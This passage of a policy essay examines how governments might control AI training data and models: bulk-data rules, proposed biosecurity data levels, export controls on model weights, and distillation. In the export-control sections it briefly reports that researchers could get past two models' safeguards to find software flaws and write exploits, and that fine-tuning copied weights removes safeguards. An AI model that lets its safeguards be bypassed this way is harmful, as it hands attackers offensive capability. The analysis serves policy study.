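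Checking customers should be easier for vendors of training data. Dagher points out that they have only a handful of well-known customers, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes successful vendors as close partners of their clients. They probably already know much about what the data is for. Some vendors might also lose little by giving up Chinese customers. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), a Chinese state media article that opposes such pressure, repeats a New York Post report that one vendor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China.

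Some commenters objected that a limit of 100 genomes would hinder ordinary science. The Department replied that the rule covers only commercial dealings and exempts federally funded research and some clinical trials. In one of the rule's examples, an American researcher can lawfully share bulk genomic data with a co-author in a country of concern because nobody pays for it. In another, the rule prohibits a researcher from accepting a grant from a university in such a country on condition of sharing the data.

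These exemptions protect a lot of research, but they also weaken the rule, because an unpaid co-author can receive the same genomes as a paying university. They also don't remove the administrative burden. One interviewee in a study the Department cites expected the work of complying with new rules to limit collaboration with researchers in countries of concern. Dagher's proposal would affect academic work less because it excludes public datasets.

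It is harder to say whether Chinese labs could get training data elsewhere. Dagher cites an estimate that four American companies have more than 75% of the market, and an American researcher who visited leading Chinese labs and found "almost no data industry" there. But ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written after hackers broke into Mercor, calls America's advantage in specialised data "rapidly vanishing". Dagher also notes that Chinese labs already make up for poor domestic data by collecting the outputs of American models. A ban on sales would give them more reason to do so.

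He answers that a ban would be worthwhile if it raised China's costs, just as chip controls are worthwhile despite smuggling. This is reasonable if the aim is to stay ahead in a commercial race, but less reassuring if it is to keep a dangerous capability out of a model altogether, because a lab that gets the data a year late, or from another supplier, can still train the model.

The personal data rule was still in the federal code in August 2026, and Dagher describes civil penalties and criminal sanctions for breaking it. A company is liable if it knew, or reasonably should have known, what it was doing. A company that sells bulk data to a buyer in a third country must make the buyer promise not to resell the data to a country of concern, and must report any suspected breach within 14 days. For custom training data, by contrast, Dagher wrote in September that "virtually no laws" govern vendors'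 dealings with Chinese AI companies. He expects whistleblowers would help enforce a new rule, since existing law offers them 10 to 30% of the penalties and the vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors.

Free speech protections limit how far either rule could reach. IEEPA does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the Justice Department interprets this exemption as protecting only expressive works, not data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". The Department also excludes anything that does not fully exist when the parties make their deal. The exemption therefore does not cover a dataset made to a buyer's specifications. It also does not cover a service that links several existing databases about the same people, because the Department regards the linking as a substantial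 alteration.

Dagher relies on this interpretation when he proposes to regulate custom data as a service. The argument is strongest for a simulated workplace that a lab has ordered. It is weaker for a finished collection of essays or worked solutions by experts, which is much more like a book. A court could also take a broader view of what counts as expressive. It would be harder still to use IEEPA against a corpus of published articles, because they already exist and were written for people to read.

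## Grading biological datasets by what a model could learn

The Justice Department's rule counts people and devices, so it does not measure whether a collection of virus data would make an AI model dangerous. Two papers from February 2026 propose a test for this. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) asked governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost all other biological data open. A companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sets out the test's grades, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), and the institutions that would apply them.

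Bloomfield and colleagues would grade a type of data by what it is "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn". An official reviewing a single record would instead ask whether someone could do harm with it, and would clear a measurement showing that a mutation disables a virus, because it is no use to an attacker. But a model needs many results of every kind to learn which mutations matter, so under Bloomfield and colleagues' approach that measurement would get the same grade as the rest of the experiment.

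### The five levels

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
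| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness and resist immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a particular use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural strains | Users who pass a screening first, inside a secure research environment |

The names echo the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales are unrelated.

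BDL-1 would cover even the genome of a virus that only makes tomato leaves curl, because a model could learn from a large collection of such genomes how this whole group of viruses is built. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 voluntarily left similar data out of training, and BDL-1 would turn that practice into a general rule about access.

In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, an author of both papers, says that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky and have to guess. Leaving data out also achieves little while it stays online, because anyone can download the finished model and fine-tune it on that data. Maiwald and colleagues did this with their protein models and restored almost all of the lost performance, even in the largest model, for less than $80 of computing, not counting the cost of finding and preparing the data.

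Bloomfield and colleagues think controlling data may be one of the most effective ways to intervene, because computing and code are now easy to get, while new biological measurements take money and expertise. They add that releasing models openly would be less worrying if the data for such fine-tuning were harder to get.

### Secure research environments

At BDL-1, a data provider would log who downloads what and why, and limit how much each user could download in a given period. At BDL-2, users would also need a physical security key, and the provider would add watermarks, which are hidden marks that help officials trace a leaked copy. Watermarks are not yet reliable, because editing the data can destroy them.

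Data at BDL-3 and BDL-4 would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which approved researchers send their programs. The programs run on isolated machines, and someone checks the results before releasing them. The researchers never receive a copy of the data. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England.

A trained model is an awkward kind of result because its weights store what it has learned. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid researchers to take out the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, even if the model had memorised none of it. The Justice Department's rule is more permissive. It lets a company license a model abroad if nobody can extract the original records from it.

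Keeping models inside the system where they were trained has drawbacks. All of Us, a health research programme of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), lets researchers build a model inside its system but not take it out, and does not let anyone use its data to train outside models. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes this restriction and concludes that All of Us may not be a suitable example for governing the biological data that developers use to train AI.

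A secure environment for AI training would also need far more computing power than existing secure environments, which have not hosted large training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, with usage fees to help cover its operating costs, so that small laboratories could afford to comply.

Some of the controls they list for the upper levels are not ready. BDL-3 calls for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from a system's administrators. Few academics have this hardware, and the authors concede that using it to mask data durably during research "may be very difficult or impossible". Another control recognises users by how they type and move the cursor, which requires tracking each person for months.

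### The Pathogen Data Board

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the detailed rules, and scientists would apply them as follows:

1. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist grades it, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the Board.
2. A committee at the institution or in the region reviews the grade by a guaranteed deadline.
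3. The Board itself reviews the most concerning types of experiment.
4. A scientist who disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

This process would apply only to newly created data, but it would cover every scientist, including those with private funding. Many earlier American rules on risky research covered only institutions that take government money. If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues want NIH to issue a first version of the rules itself, as it did for research on human subjects, although that version would again leave out institutions that take no government money.

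The deadline and the appeal are a response to scientists' experience with NIH, whose committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing them is difficult or impossible. According to the National Academies, many researchers also resented that only federal employees sat on the committee for one large NIH database. All of Us approves people rather than projects. Users take a course, pass an exam and accept a code of conduct, and their institution signs a contract taking responsibility for them. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed. A system like this would suit BDL-2, where identity is the main check, better than BDL-3, where someone has to approve each use.

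Bloomfield and colleagues do not say how long a decision should take. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, suggests what a government might offer. It gives an independent panel 90 days to review certain experiments on pathogens, but only "to the extent practicable", so a scientist could not rely on that deadline.

The grades are still vague. The authors criticise existing policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, yet their own definitions use the same phrase. They call the levels preliminary and expect the Board to replace the general wording with objective rules that name particular families of viruses. Until someone writes those rules, two committees could easily grade the same dataset differently.

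### Quantities and combinations of data

If a grade depends only on the type of data, one virus genome gets the same grade as a million, although a model would learn almost nothing from one. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the Board's rules to specify quantities as well, but they suggest no figures. The Board could train models on samples of increasing size and find the size at which a capability appears, which would give it better evidence for its figures than the Justice Department had. It would have to repeat these tests, because better training methods would lower the amount of data needed.

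A threshold for each experiment would also leave a gap. Suppose the rules restricted datasets of more than 5,000 measurements, and ten laboratories each published 4,900. Anyone could then download 49,000. The Justice Department's example of 50 companies each selling 99 genomes shows the same gap, but there the buyer has to make 50 purchases, whereas anyone can combine published datasets for free. To close the gap, the Board would have to consider what other laboratories had already released before grading a new experiment. Similar experiments could then get different grades depending on which came first.

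The paper also suggests software that watches for suspicious behaviour, such as a user who combines datasets in an unusual way, suddenly downloads much more than before or logs in from an unexpected country. The software would not need to read anyone's research. However, nobody has good records of normal behaviour to compare with, so false alarms could be common. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 scientists each month, someone would have to investigate 200 innocent people. It would also miss any combination that included BDL-0 data, unless the provider of that data chose to monitor it.

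The scale is based on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it. Maiwald and colleagues call their results encouraging for data controls because their models mostly had to see proteins from a family of viruses to become good at predicting them. But extra training on harmless measurements of non-viral proteins, which would be BDL-0, closed 63% of the original gap between a filtered model and the unfiltered one on one set of viral tests. It closed 33% of the gap on a second set, whose proteins were less like those in the extra training data.

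Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise well enough from large volumes of sequences alone, but it is hard to see how a revision would help. The Board could move new virus sequences to a higher level, but the public archives already hold millions of them, so the proposal would offer the least protection in the case where aggregation is most powerful.

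### Open science and scarce data

The National Academies reached a rather different conclusion a year earlier. They argued that nobody can identify in advance the data points whose removal would stop a model from making dangerous predictions, such as how to make a virus more virulent, but still let it make useful ones, such as whether a modified virus is safe to use in a vaccine. The main option would be to exclude large amounts of data, which they considered impractical and likely to hinder research, since the best models train on all the data available.

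This is a good argument against picking out dangerous records one by one, but it is weaker against the BDL proposal, which grades whole types of data and lets approved scientists keep using them. The amount of data restricted may also be small. The narrowest filter that Maiwald and colleagues tested, which covered viruses that infect humans, removed only about a thousandth of the entries and hardly affected predictions about non-viral proteins. However, the models got worse at predicting proteins from the virus families it removed, and someone designing a vaccine against those viruses might need the same predictions. The National Academies were right that a filter cannot separate harmful uses from beneficial ones, so under the BDL proposal the people who decide which scientists get access would have to do it.

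The effect of restricting data depends on how much is already public. NIH and its commercial partners host more than 50 petabytes of raw genetic sequence data, and Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant protein data is in the public domain. Restricting new BDL-1 data would make little difference to a model that can train on the existing archives.

Data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour is much scarcer. Even for the virus that causes COVID-19, comprehensive data covers only a small fraction of the possible mutations, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models*, which summarises the National Academies' findings. The National Academies said this shortage was largely why models at the time could not design a new pathogen or reliably predict how easily a virus spreads.

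The case for BDL-3 and BDL-4 is stronger than the case for BDL-1 because most of the data they would protect does not exist yet. That may change. The National Academies recommend that federal agencies create large public datasets for training biological AI, and according to Axios, the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets. If either effort included detailed measurements of dangerous viruses, it would produce the data that BDL-3 and BDL-4 are meant to restrict.

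### The first weeks of an outbreak

Open data is especially valuable when a new disease appears. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia writer who admires the BDL proposal imagines applying it in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used these data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research might have counted as BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

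The proposal includes an exception for this situation. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, and in their *Science* article they recommend that panels of experts grant such exceptions. But in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide without knowing how far the virus would spread, and it might not even have met yet. A review that began on 10 January and took 90 days would have ended on 9 April.

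A sensible minimum dataset size could solve part of this problem. It would exempt the first few genomes of any new virus, but not large sets of laboratory measurements. For those, a government could lift restrictions automatically when doctors report a cluster of cases of an unknown disease, and let a panel restore them later. But nobody can recall data once it is public, and the upper levels are meant to cover dangerous new viruses in particular.

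### The response by late 2026

Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, which made the levels sound more widely accepted than they were. According to the abstract of the *Science* article by Bloomfield and colleagues, those researchers had endorsed an earlier appeal for a system of data access control, made after a conference at Asilomar in California. The levels are a later attempt to design such a system.

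No government appears to have adopted these data levels. The U.S. Government's July policy ends federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, which may reduce the amount of BDL-4 data that scientists create. But it doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a country or institution of concern is involved. The policy's main provision on AI is a group of officials who will monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). NIH (2025) has proposed new rules on controlled access to data, but they are meant to protect research participants, as Seger explains in *NIH Seeks Input on Draft Policies to Protect Human Participant Research Data* (2026).

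The general idea has gained support outside government. In August 2026, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommended a federal office for biological data, access controls based on the data's sensitivity, and more openness from AI developers about the biological data they train on. A report from the research organisation RAND that month also called for protecting biological datasets. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, argues in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that the government could pay for ambitious new datasets and still reserve those that are easiest to misuse for legitimate scientists. Guerra is more concerned about open academic data than about drug companies' data, which is mostly private already.

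The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced in October that a new laboratory, backed by up to £300 million from the government and companies, would use AI to make Britain more resilient to biological threats.

Restrictions in one country would not stop laboratories elsewhere from publishing similar data, which anyone could then download. Bloomfield and colleagues say that in the long run their scheme will work only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They expect agreement to be difficult, but they think it is possible because no country benefits if these capabilities spread. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend talks with China about the risks of AI-enabled biotechnology, modelled on earlier talks about nuclear terrorism.

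The United States could still achieve a good deal by acting first. According to Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and law, most of the data that would fall into the higher levels comes from American laboratories. American rules would therefore cover much of the new data, unless those laboratories moved their experiments abroad or foreign laboratories began producing more.

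## Controlling the trained model and its answers

Rules about data apply before training, when nobody can be sure what a model will learn. A government can also control the finished model. Whatever the model learned is in its weights, so the government doesn't have to decide which of a million harmless papers matter. *AI Companies Going Global* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, says regulators are moving from controls on single items to scrutiny of computing power, models, technology and delivery as a whole.

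Officials still have to decide which facts about a model make it subject to controls. Between January 2025 and October 2026, the United States and China tried three: the amount of computing used in training, the model's capabilities together with its likely users, and the origin of its training data.

### Computing power

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips. According to a digest by the Chinese think tank CCID, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it also created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish them. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to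 send the weights abroad, with an exception for companies based in close allies.

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. A developer with a corpus of ten trillion tokens would therefore reach the threshold with a model of about 1.7 trillion weights:

6 × (1.67 × 10¹²) × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶.

The developer can do this calculation before training starts, and nobody has to know which documents, or even which subjects, are dangerous. In principle, the rule could have covered a capability that emerged unnoticed from a broad corpus.

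The threshold would have missed specialised models. Training Evo 2, which has 40 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or a forty-fifth of the threshold. Its developers left out the viruses that infect humans, but including them would hardly have changed the total. The number of operations measures how much training a developer did, so it gives almost no information about what was in the data.

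A fixed threshold also covers less as training methods improve. Patel and Han measured gains from newer corpora and newer designs. If those gains multiply and hold for large models, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would later take about 1/44 as many.

The rule did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful open one. Requiring a licence for a closed model would achieve little if a rival could already download one at least as good. But each large open release would have widened the exemption, whether or not the new model was dangerous.

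In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### The order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports that the firm summarises, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. A user who did so could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits.

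Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and it switched off both models for everyone. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, for Claude Mythos 5 but not for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved Claude Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order after at most 24 days. A trade office in Shenzhen noted the withdrawal on 6 July in its *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026).

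The order deals with aggregation more directly than any rule about data does, because officials did not need to show that a document was dangerous, or even know what was in the corpus. The order would have applied whether the models had learned to find software flaws from a few hacking manuals or from millions of ordinary programs.

However, someone had to discover the capability first, and in this case the warning came from outside the government, after Anthropic had deployed the models. Evaluators can test for skills they have thought of, such as exploiting software, but they can easily miss a latent fact or an unfamiliar skill. An official who relies on this trigger needs good tests and enough time to run them before release.

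Safeguards also affect what a model can do for a user. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and fix reported faults. Someone who has copied the weights can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. This is a good reason to control weights more strictly than remote access to the same model, but the June order required a licence for both.

Mayer Brown describes the two legal grounds that the Commerce Department gave:

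- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The EAR lets it require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get them.

The firm thinks the reports about the models gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it knows of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

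The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996. The letter did not identify the items for which the two models were "required", which is how the EAR normally connects technology to its control list. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

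A letter to one company gives other developers no standard to follow. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could identify the technical features that make a model a concern, then publish a control in a temporary category of its list. A published control would be fairer than secret letters, but the Bureau would have to describe a capability precisely enough for a developer to test for it.

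### China's rule on the origin of data

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. CSET explains that the catalogue bans the export of some technologies outright and restricts the export of a much longer list. The official text, in Xinhua's *Two Ministries Seek Public Comment* (2026), lists 40 additions, 23 on AI and the rest on biomedicine and solar power.

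Several of the AI entries use triggers like the American ones. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion weights;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

A separate entry would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI. *Commerce Ministry Explains Catalogue Revision* (Xie and Huang, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who cited attacks on critical infrastructure as a reason for the entry.

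The draft's data-based trigger has no close American equivalent. It would prohibit exporting large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and restrict exporting those trained on its "important data". According to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, a commentary sympathetic to the government, this applies however small the model is. The trigger could therefore cover a model the size of Evo 2, which would fall far below the computing threshold.

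Both terms come from China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021. The law grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered, destroyed or misused it. It defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the national economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests.

The law leaves ministries and regions to list important data. Regulations that took effect in January 2025 add a general definition. Data is important if it comes from particular fields, groups or regions, or is "of a certain precision and scale", and could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Scale can therefore help make data important, as it does under the American rule with bulk thresholds, but the definition sets no numerical threshold.

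Some official lists refer to aggregation explicitly. The *Data Export Management List* (2025) of Beijing's free trade zone sets out the data that companies must submit for a security assessment before sending it abroad. For the car industry, the list includes street images, geographic information and counts of people or vehicles from which someone could work out the location of military zones or defence plants "after aggregation and analysis". A million photographs from car cameras could reveal which unmarked gate lorries use, much as Strava's map revealed military bases, even if each photograph shows only a lorry on a public road.

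China's State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, similarly requires government bodies to strengthen protection of data that becomes a state secret when combined or linked. This resembles classification by compilation in the United States, although the provision itself does not require an official to describe the new association or the damage that disclosing it would cause.

Together, these provisions come closer to a rule about aggregation risk than anything in American export control law. Officials can grade a dataset by what it reveals in bulk, and a model trained on it is then controlled too. Unlike the American rule on bulk personal data, the Chinese draft would apply to a model because of its training data, even if the model could not reproduce any record.

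But the trigger protects China's own secrets and is not a general test for dangerous capabilities. A Chinese model trained on American military data would not meet it. Neither would a model trained on ordinary toxicity measurements, unless Chinese officials had listed those measurements as important. The draft could also restrict a harmless program that detects potholes if its developer had trained it on street images taken near an army base.

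It is also hard to enforce by examining the model, so an inspector would have to rely on the developer's records. Developers themselves may not know whether they used listed data, since someone who collects text from millions of websites is unlikely to be able to check each page against the lists of every ministry and region. Chinese rules on sending data abroad ease a similar problem by requiring companies to treat data as important only if officials have told them it is or have published a notice saying so.

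TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that Chinese officials also discussed controlling training data itself earlier in 2026, and that people in the industry warned them about the effects of tighter controls.

The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November 2026. The prohibitions and restrictions do not apply until a final version takes effect, but since 16 October an interim rule has required companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license its use abroad or come under foreign control.

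### Traces of controlled data

A developer might include a little controlled data by accident, and a rule with no allowance for this could restrict nearly every large Chinese model. The draft reportedly exempts traces that make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and do not materially improve the model's capability.

In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 0.1% is ten billion tokens, or ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each, which might be enough for all of a ministry's files. Ten billion tokens is slightly more than the nine-billion-token public corpus that resembled most of GPT-2's training data.

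A small share of the data can contribute a lot to what a model can do, so a reviewer who looks only at percentages could underestimate its effect. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments, proteins from viruses that infect humans made up just over 0.1% of the data, but removing them weakened predictions of viral proteins nearly two-thirds as much as removing all viral proteins did.

Developers could also reduce the percentage of important data without removing any of it. Suppose ten billion tokens in a corpus of five trillion, or 0.2%, are important data. If the developer adds another five trillion tokens of ordinary text, the share falls to 0.1%. The model still trains on all of the important data and may learn just as much from it.

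With fine-tuning, the percentage of core data depends on which training data is counted. If a developer trains a model on ten trillion ordinary tokens and then fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of core data, core data makes up 0.01% of all the training data but 100% of the fine-tuning data. The second figure is more relevant because fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model a great deal, as when ninety answers were enough to give one model Hitler's persona.

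The capability condition is therefore the more important half of the exception. To apply it properly, a developer would have to train the model both with and without the controlled data, which would roughly double the cost. Most would instead test small models and assume that large ones behave the same. This could underestimate the effect, since removing data on viruses or medicine weakened larger models more than smaller ones. The ministries could deal with some of these problems by requiring a test on the subject the data covers.

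### Distillation

A government can keep a model's weights at home and still lose much of what is in them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its usual form, a developer:

1. collects a large number of questions or tasks;
2. has the stronger model answer them;
3. discards the answers that are wrong or badly written;
4. fine-tunes a weaker model on the rest.

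Each answer may be ordinary, such as a correct proof for a school geometry problem or a short program that sorts a list, but training on many of them can give the weaker model a general skill that no single answer contains. Distillation is therefore a form of aggregation that collects a model's outputs instead of documents. It has an advantage over collecting text from the web because the developer can ask for exactly the examples it needs.

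An early experiment shows how much a model's outputs can convey together. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small model to recognise handwritten digits from the outputs of a larger one. They left every 3 out of the small model's training images, so a person checking those images one by one would have found none. But the larger model's outputs were probabilities for all ten digits, so a badly drawn 8 might come with a small probability of being a 3. From these probabilities, the small model learned to recognise 98.6% of the 3s in a test, once the researchers had corrected its tendency to underestimate how common 3s were.

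Commercial language models usually return only text, which conveys much less than a full set of probabilities, but text can be enough to pass a model's abilities to another model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 outputs, most of them worked solutions from its own stronger model, R1. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 72.6% of the questions in a difficult American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same open model by rewarding it for correct answers, the model scored 47.0%.

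That comparison suggests that a strong model's worked solutions can transfer a skill more effectively than a lot of independent practice, though it does not show that every skill can be transferred this way. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but closer tests showed that the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and were hardly any better at tasks the answers did not cover. The weaker model presumably needs enough ability to make use of the examples, and the examples have to show the skill being used.

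### How much distillation explains

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, which is a large dataset for fine-tuning but only 0.16% of a ten-trillion-token corpus.

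On 8 September, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Two days later, Anthropic published a report that, according to Caixin's *Anthropic Says Chinese Models Leaked Chinese Users' Data* (2026), alleged that Chinese laboratories had passed their own users' data to Anthropic's models while distilling them. If so, the laboratories were sending data out of China to get the models' answers, and data export rules like Beijing's might have applied to their questions.

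China's commerce ministry replied that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that in July the ministry had itself accused "many American artificial intelligence enterprises" of distilling Chinese models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which makes complaints about distilling them harder to compare with complaints about distilling closed models.

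Independent evidence of the practice comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It found Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. This makes a blanket denial hard to accept, but does not establish how much the practice improved the Chinese models.

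An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese laboratories also do their own research, buy training data from American vendors and use large amounts of computing power, any of which could account for part of the progress.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model gained from them. DeepSeek allegedly accounted for about 1% of Anthropic's total, but a model could learn more from a small set of excellent worked solutions than from millions of casual conversations. Only the companies that have the American outputs and the full training recipe could measure the effect, by training a model without those outputs, and they have little reason to publish the result.

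The uncertainty matters for policy. If distillation explains most of the Chinese laboratories' progress, controlling weights alone would do little to keep American capabilities from them. If it explains only a small part, strict limits on access would cost American companies a lot of foreign business without slowing their rivals much.

### Whether a reply to a prompt is an export

A company that sends a copy of controlled weights abroad is undoubtedly exporting them, but the law is much less clear when the weights stay on a server in Virginia and someone in Toronto queries the model.

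Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had consistently said, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, when the order on Anthropic's models treated remote access as a controlled "release". A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau explicit power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the Bureau lacks that power now. The Commerce Department withdrew the order, but that did not settle whether existing law lets the Bureau control remote access.

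Some of a model's answers may be controlled technical data even if access to the model is not controlled. This might justify screening answers, but screening would not stop distillation, because each answer about geometry or sorting is harmless on its own. Judging answers one at a time would repeat the mistake of reviewing datasets item by item.

A licence requirement for all foreign access would cover distillation, but also every foreign student who wants help with an essay. A limit on the number of replies to each customer would be narrower and work somewhat like a bulk threshold. But a foreign insurer that uses a model to summarise millions of claims might send more prompts than a laboratory distilling it. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would be modest for a business customer. A developer would have to look at the pattern of questions as well as their number, and could still mistake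 a company testing its product for a distiller.

China's draft takes the opposite approach from the June order. According to Xie and Huang, the spokesperson said the key issue is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad would be exporting technology, though it could get automatic approval in lower-risk cases, such as using its own cloud. Letting foreigners use the same model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count as an export.

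This leaves a gap in the rule about important data. A foreign company could query a restricted Chinese model through its programming interface, then train its own model on the answers. If the Chinese model had inferred something sensitive from street images, the foreign model might learn it too, even though neither the images nor the weights had left China. The spokesperson's assurance about remote access concerned restricted models, so it may not apply to a model trained on core data, whose export the draft would prohibit.

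The draft also leaves out small versions of models that run on a user's own device. The weights of these versions do end up abroad, so the government seems to be relying on them being too weak to matter. Developers can make small models stronger through distillation, among other methods.

The table compares the three triggers on their main strengths and weaknesses.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
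|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training (Diffusion Rule) | Very large closed models, including ones with capabilities nobody has noticed | Small specialised models, and models improved cheaply by distillation |
| Capability and likely user (order of June 2026) | A capability from any source, once someone has found it | Capabilities that nobody has tested for |
| Origin of the data (Chinese draft) | Models of any size trained on data that officials consider sensitive, even in bulk only | Dangerous models trained on ordinary or foreign data, and models trained on another model's answers |

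The computing trigger in particular can miss distillation. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on 16 billion tokens of answers takes about 6.7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/15,000 of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. Training the weaker model in the first place takes much more, but a developer can skip that step by starting from an open-weight model.

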